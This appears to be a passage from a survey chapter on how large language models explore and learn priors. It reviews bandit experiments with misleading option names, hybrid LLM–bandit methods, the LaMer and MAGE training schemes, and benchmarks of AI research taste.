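Large language models provide a much larger-scale test of learned priors than the agents in the previous section. They learn to predict text that nobody designed as a set of tasks. Binz and colleagues regard them as meta-learners whose task distribution is the whole internet. If that is right, language models rely less on hand-chosen hypotheses than any agent trained in a simulator does.

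Training on text gives a language model expectations about many actions it has never taken, which could save it a lot of exploration. But predicting text doesn't reward the model for gathering information it lacks. Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) tested language models on bandit problems in *Can large language models explore in-context?* and found that the models rarely explored well without help, such as a summary of past results in place of the raw record.

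### When the names of the options mislead

Some newer models explore simple bandits well, as long as the options have meaningless names. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models ten turns on three arms that paid 75, 50 and 25. The payouts in the main comparison had no noise, so pulling each arm once was enough to find the best. The prompt summarised how often the model had chosen each arm and the arm's average payout. Some prompts described a plain bandit, and others described a farmer choosing fields or a website recommending clothes.

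The researchers varied only the names of the arms:

- **Random strings**, such as "f4tjo5".
- **Ranks**, such as "Highest Reward" and "Lowest Reward".
- **Praise or blame**, such as "fabulous" and "awful".
- **World knowledge**, such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert", or a heavy parka for a user in a cold climate.

The best arm had the best-sounding name in the helpful version. To make the misleading version, the researchers swapped the names of the best and worst arms.

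They measured regret (lost reward) as a share of the largest possible loss. An agent that tries each arm once and then keeps the best loses 25 + 50 = 75 out of a possible 500, a regret of 0.15. UCB1, a standard hand-designed bandit algorithm that ignores names, scored exactly that. In the clothing version, the results were:

| Method | Random strings | Ranks, helpful | Ranks, misleading | World knowledge, helpful | World knowledge, misleading |
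|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

When the arms had random strings as names, Qwen and Gemini did about as well as UCB1. Helpful names let Qwen and OLMo beat UCB1 easily, because they went straight to the best arm. With misleading ranks as names, OLMo chose the worst arm on every turn of every run. Words of praise and blame had a weaker effect in most cases.

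Austin and colleagues count any influence of the names as a departure from correct decision-making, which seems too strict because names are usually informative outside the laboratory. With these payouts, trying every arm once loses 75 if the names are right and gains 425 if they are swapped, so it is worthwhile only if the names are swapped in more than 15% of cases. An agent with good reason to trust names should stay with the best-sounding arm, as long as it can't tell whether 25 is a poor payout. It may be acting sensibly on a prior that doesn't fit its new environment, like the agent in the previous section that never tried arm B.

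This defence does not apply to everything the models did. In one clothing run with misleading names, Gemini was recommending shirts to a user in a cold climate. It had tried a flannel shirt, which gave a reward of 25, and a midweight T-shirt, which gave 50. The warmer shirt had the lower reward, which was already evidence against relying on the names. But Gemini wrote that the untried tank top, which had a reward of 75, was "objectively the worst choice" for the cold, and on the next turn it chose the flannel shirt again.

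Warning the models that names might mislead helped only a little. For Qwen with misleading ranks in the clothing version, the warning reduced regret from 0.90 to 0.78, and adding the sentence "Make sure to explore" reduced it to 0.19. With helpful ranks, the same two additions raised regret from 0.01 to about 0.17, slightly worse than UCB1. The instruction therefore removed most of the prior's harm but also its benefit, so the person writing the prompt had to know which mattered more.

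The sign of the rewards also affected how much the models explored. Subtracting 100 from every payout made the payouts negative without changing which arm was best or by how much, but the models explored far more. OLMo's regret with misleading ranks in the clothing version fell from 1.00 to 0.38. In a separate test, the researchers chose the model's first arm and set its reward between −2 and 2. Qwen and OLMo became much more likely to switch arms once the reward fell below zero. Austin and colleagues suggest that the models evaluate rewards relative to a scale learned from text. This fits the results, though the experiments test only behaviour.

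Each condition had only ten runs, and none of the three models is among the strongest of late 2026. Qwen and OLMo could write at most 150 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning per turn. Gemini had no such limit and was much harder to mislead, so some of the largest errors may be due to the limit. Even so, when the researchers increased the number of arms to five, Gemini's regret with misleading ranks on the plain bandit rose from 0.27 to 0.60, and it tried fewer than three of the five arms on average.

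### Combining a text prior with a hand-written rule

An agent can keep the benefit of a text prior while using a separate rule to decide when to explore. In *When Do We Need LLMs?*, Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026) asked a language model several times to predict the reward of each option, then chose the option with the highest sum of the average prediction and the spread of the predictions. They used the spread as a measure of uncertainty, so the rule can choose an option because its average prediction is high or because its predictions vary widely.

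On simulated film recommendations where the reward depended on features of the text, the best version of this method had a total regret of 2.6, compared with 8.2 and 10.2 for two numerical bandit algorithms. A numerical algorithm did better when the reward was a simple linear function of numbers. On the whole, Berdica and colleagues found that numerical bandits that need little compute matched or beat the language-model methods if they received the text as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network computes to represent meaning. Because embeddings also come from training on text, both designs used a learned prior for expectations and a formula written by experts for exploration.

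### Gathering evidence and using it

A bandit score depends on two skills, choosing what to test and drawing the right conclusion from the results. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separates them with a game that has no misleading names. One of four buttons, labeled A to D, shows red 90% of the time, and the others show it half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three buttons covered in each round, and must then say which one is biased. The presses themselves earn nothing.

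Each button starts with a 25% chance of being the biased one. If button A shows red, its chance rises to 37.5%, because red is 1.8 times as likely from the biased button as from the others. If it shows green, its chance falls to about 6%. The best strategy is to always press the available button that is most likely to be biased, then name the most likely one at the end. This strategy succeeds in 67.8% of games.

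To find out where a player loses accuracy, the researchers took the evidence the player had gathered and worked out how often a perfect reasoner would have succeeded with it. The gap between 67.8% and that figure is the loss from poor sampling. The gap between that figure and the player's actual success rate is the loss from poor inference. In percentage points, the average losses were:

| Player | Sampling | Inference |
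|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Models with extended reasoning | 5.1 | 2.9 |

People succeeded in about 61% of games, about the same as the best model, GPT-5 mini, but people and models had opposite weaknesses. Several reasoning models matched or beat people at inference, but every model lost more than people did at sampling, significantly so in all but one condition. Letting eight of the models reason at length cut their inference loss by 10.9 points on average and their sampling loss by only 3.0. Too little reasoning during sampling doesn't seem to explain this, because gpt-oss-20b, the only model whose reasoning the researchers compared across the two tasks, wrote more when choosing a button than when giving its final answer.

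The comparison with people is imperfect because people's screens prevented them from pressing covered buttons, while models sometimes chose one and wasted the round. This may account for part of the models' sampling loss. Reasoning's benefit for sampling was still smaller when Guiomar and colleagues excluded games with such mistakes. They also tested Centaur, a language model that other researchers had fine-tuned on human choices in psychology experiments. It performed close to chance, so training on people's decisions had not taught it how people explore in these games.

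### Giving credit to later attempts

Developers can also train a language model to explore. LaMer, a method from Jiang and colleagues, gives the model up to three attempts at each training task, all from the same starting point. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to do next. The prompt for the next attempt then includes this reflection and the record of the failed attempt. This makes LaMer a form of memory-based meta-learning, with the prompt as the memory.

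Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with the rewards that follow in the same attempt. LaMer also credits it with later attempts, at a discount of 0.6 for each step:

credit = reward in the rest of this attempt + 0.6 × reward in the next + 0.36 × reward in the one after

Suppose a model has two attempts and can begin in one of two ways. It can make its best guess, which works 30% of the time and teaches it nothing if it fails. Or it can probe the task, which works only 10% of the time but raises the chance of success on the second attempt to 80%. If success is worth 1, ordinary reinforcement learning credits guessing with 0.30 and probing with 0.10, so it trains the model to guess. Under LaMer's rule the totals are

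guessing: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3 ≈ 0.43

probing: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.53

Now training favours probing. With a discount of 0.3, it would favour guessing again, by 0.36 to 0.32. The best discount therefore depends on how much the agent can learn from a failed attempt. In the experiments, 0.6 worked well on Sokoban and Webshop, while MineSweeper benefited from 0.9.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion weights, on these three tasks. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, MineSweeper requires working out where mines are hidden, and Webshop is a simulated shopping site. They compared LaMer with GiGPO, the strongest of four ordinary reinforcement learning methods, using the same number of attempts for each training update. The percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts was:

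| Task | Training | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

After three attempts, LaMer led by about 12 points on Sokoban, 19 on MineSweeper and 14 on Webshop. (The paper's abstract swaps the last two gains.) LaMer did worse on the first attempt at MineSweeper and Webshop, as expected of a model that uses that attempt partly to gather information. GiGPO would therefore be the better choice on those two tasks for someone who needs the right answer first time. In Sokoban the whole board is visible, so the gain probably comes more from learning from mistakes than from uncovering hidden facts.

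Removing the reflections from the prompt, leaving only the records of earlier attempts, cut success on Sokoban after three attempts from 55.9% to 34.8%. Removing the records instead improved results slightly on Sokoban and Webshop and by six points on MineSweeper, which suggests that a good reflection works somewhat like a sufficient statistic, keeping the useful information in the records.

LaMer's training also transferred to harder and unfamiliar tasks. When the researchers added boxes to Sokoban and mines to MineSweeper, both LaMer and the models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did worse, but at the hardest settings LaMer still led by 10 points in Sokoban and 5 in MineSweeper. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, they trained on four kinds of chore and tested on two others. LaMer succeeded 81.0% of the time at cooling an object and putting it somewhere, against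 58.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning. On chores with two objects, the figures were 50.2% and 36.0%. These chores are similar to the training ones, which included heating an object and putting it somewhere, so the results are little evidence of how well LaMer would do on very different tasks.

LaMer seems to have avoided the worst of the meta-exploration problem, in which training can't reinforce good exploration because it never encounters any. The text prior may have helped, since Qwen3-4B varied its behaviour more before this training than either trained model did afterwards, although it rarely succeeded. LaMer kept more of this variety than ordinary reinforcement learning, which removed much of it. A failed attempt carried no penalty beyond the delay, so these tasks, like AdA's, don't test whether a model will give up reward to explore. LaMer took about twice as long to train as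 ordinary reinforcement learning because each attempt has to wait for the one before it.

### Learning an opponent's habits

In a game, the unknown part of the task can be the other player. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to play three games in a row against the same opponent, drawn from a pool of fixed strategies that acts as the model's prior. In noughts and crosses, the pool includes search programs, players that favour certain patterns and players that move at random. The model is not told which opponent it faces and has to work this out from the earlier games and its own written reflections.

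MAGE rewards improvement. Each game counts for its result minus the result of the game before. If the three results are R₁, R₂ and R₃, the total is

R₁ + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) = R₃

so a model can lose the early games at no cost if this helps it win the last. In practice MAGE also discounts later games by 0.6, as LaMer does, so the early results do not cancel exactly.

By the final game against a search program, MAGE had a success rate of 67.2%, compared with 60.2% for LaMer and 41.4% for GiGPO. Against a stronger search program that was not in the pool, MAGE drew every time. A draw is the best possible result against perfect play, but a player with one sound defensive strategy would also draw, without studying the opponent. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, MAGE and GiGPO tied. The main evidence that MAGE learned to exploit particular opponents is therefore its lead over GiGPO in the first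 test.

The mix of players in the pool affected the result, as the theory of learned priors predicts. When Yang and colleagues filled more of the pool with patterned players, the model's success rate against the search program fell to 57.8%. A model trained against a single opponent did slightly better against that opponent but took longer to adapt to the stronger program.

These experiments also raise doubts about whether LaMer's advantage is reliable. Yang and colleagues retrained LaMer and GiGPO on the same base model, this time letting it reason step by step before acting. LaMer beat GiGPO clearly at noughts and crosses and narrowly on ALFWorld. It lost on the other three tasks, including two it had won before: Sokoban (68.8% against 71.9%) and Webshop (70.3% against 79.7%). MAGE scored 77.3% on Sokoban and 100% on Webshop. Crediting later attempts can clearly work, but whether it helps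 or hurts, and by how much, depends on details such as how the model reasons and how the reward is defined.

### Choosing experiments and proposing methods

The models in these studies are mostly small or inexpensive, but leading models are quickly getting better at designing and interpreting experiments, which is one part of real research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. For each problem, a model designed one experiment after another and drew conclusions from the results. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt at each as the standard.

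Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing the experiments needed to reach a given score. A model that matches the expert's score with half the computing counts as twice as efficient. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The three-month figure is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the problems private, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

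The evidence on open-ended research is less encouraging. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws on two case studies. In each, agents had six days to answer the central question of an unpublished paper, and they did all the engineering without human help. The papers' authors graded the results, and the researchers who ran the tests concluded that agents can't yet do this kind of research.

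Models also have trouble proposing specific methods. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models write research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but were much worse at matching the concrete approaches. The measure is debatable because a good idea that nobody else had would score badly.

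Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested how well models judge AI safety proposals. In 60% of cases, Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers about which of two proposals was better. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimated figure for another human researcher was 77%.

The contrast may arise because choosing experiments and proposing methods make different demands on a prior. In *TasteVal* the problem is fixed, and a model can make progress by testing variations on familiar ideas. But a model may give almost no probability to a new method, and then testing other ideas efficiently will not lead to it. The results of *IdeaTaste* fit this explanation, since the models found the right directions but not the specific approaches, although they don't test it directly.

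The human standards also differ. The experts in *TasteVal* made a few attempts at an assigned problem. *IdeaTaste* compares models with the published work of whole research communities, which is a harder standard. One test measures computing and the other measures similarity to later papers, so comparing them doesn't measure a single gap.

*TasteVal* also doesn't separate the two skills that Guiomar and colleagues measured, sampling and inference. A model could use less compute than an expert because it picks more informative experiments or because it learns more from ordinary ones. The second possibility is worth testing, since reasoning models in the button game were better at inference than at sampling.

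None of these results shows that meta-learning explains what the models can or can't do. Developers train the strongest models on huge amounts of text, including research papers, and then use reinforcement learning on mostly unpublished tasks. A model might choose experiments well because it has read about thousands of similar ones, because it has practised, or because it reasons better in general. To test whether learning across attempts contributes, researchers would need to train two copies of the same model on the same tasks and give only one of them credit for later attempts, as Jiang and colleagues did with a much smaller model.
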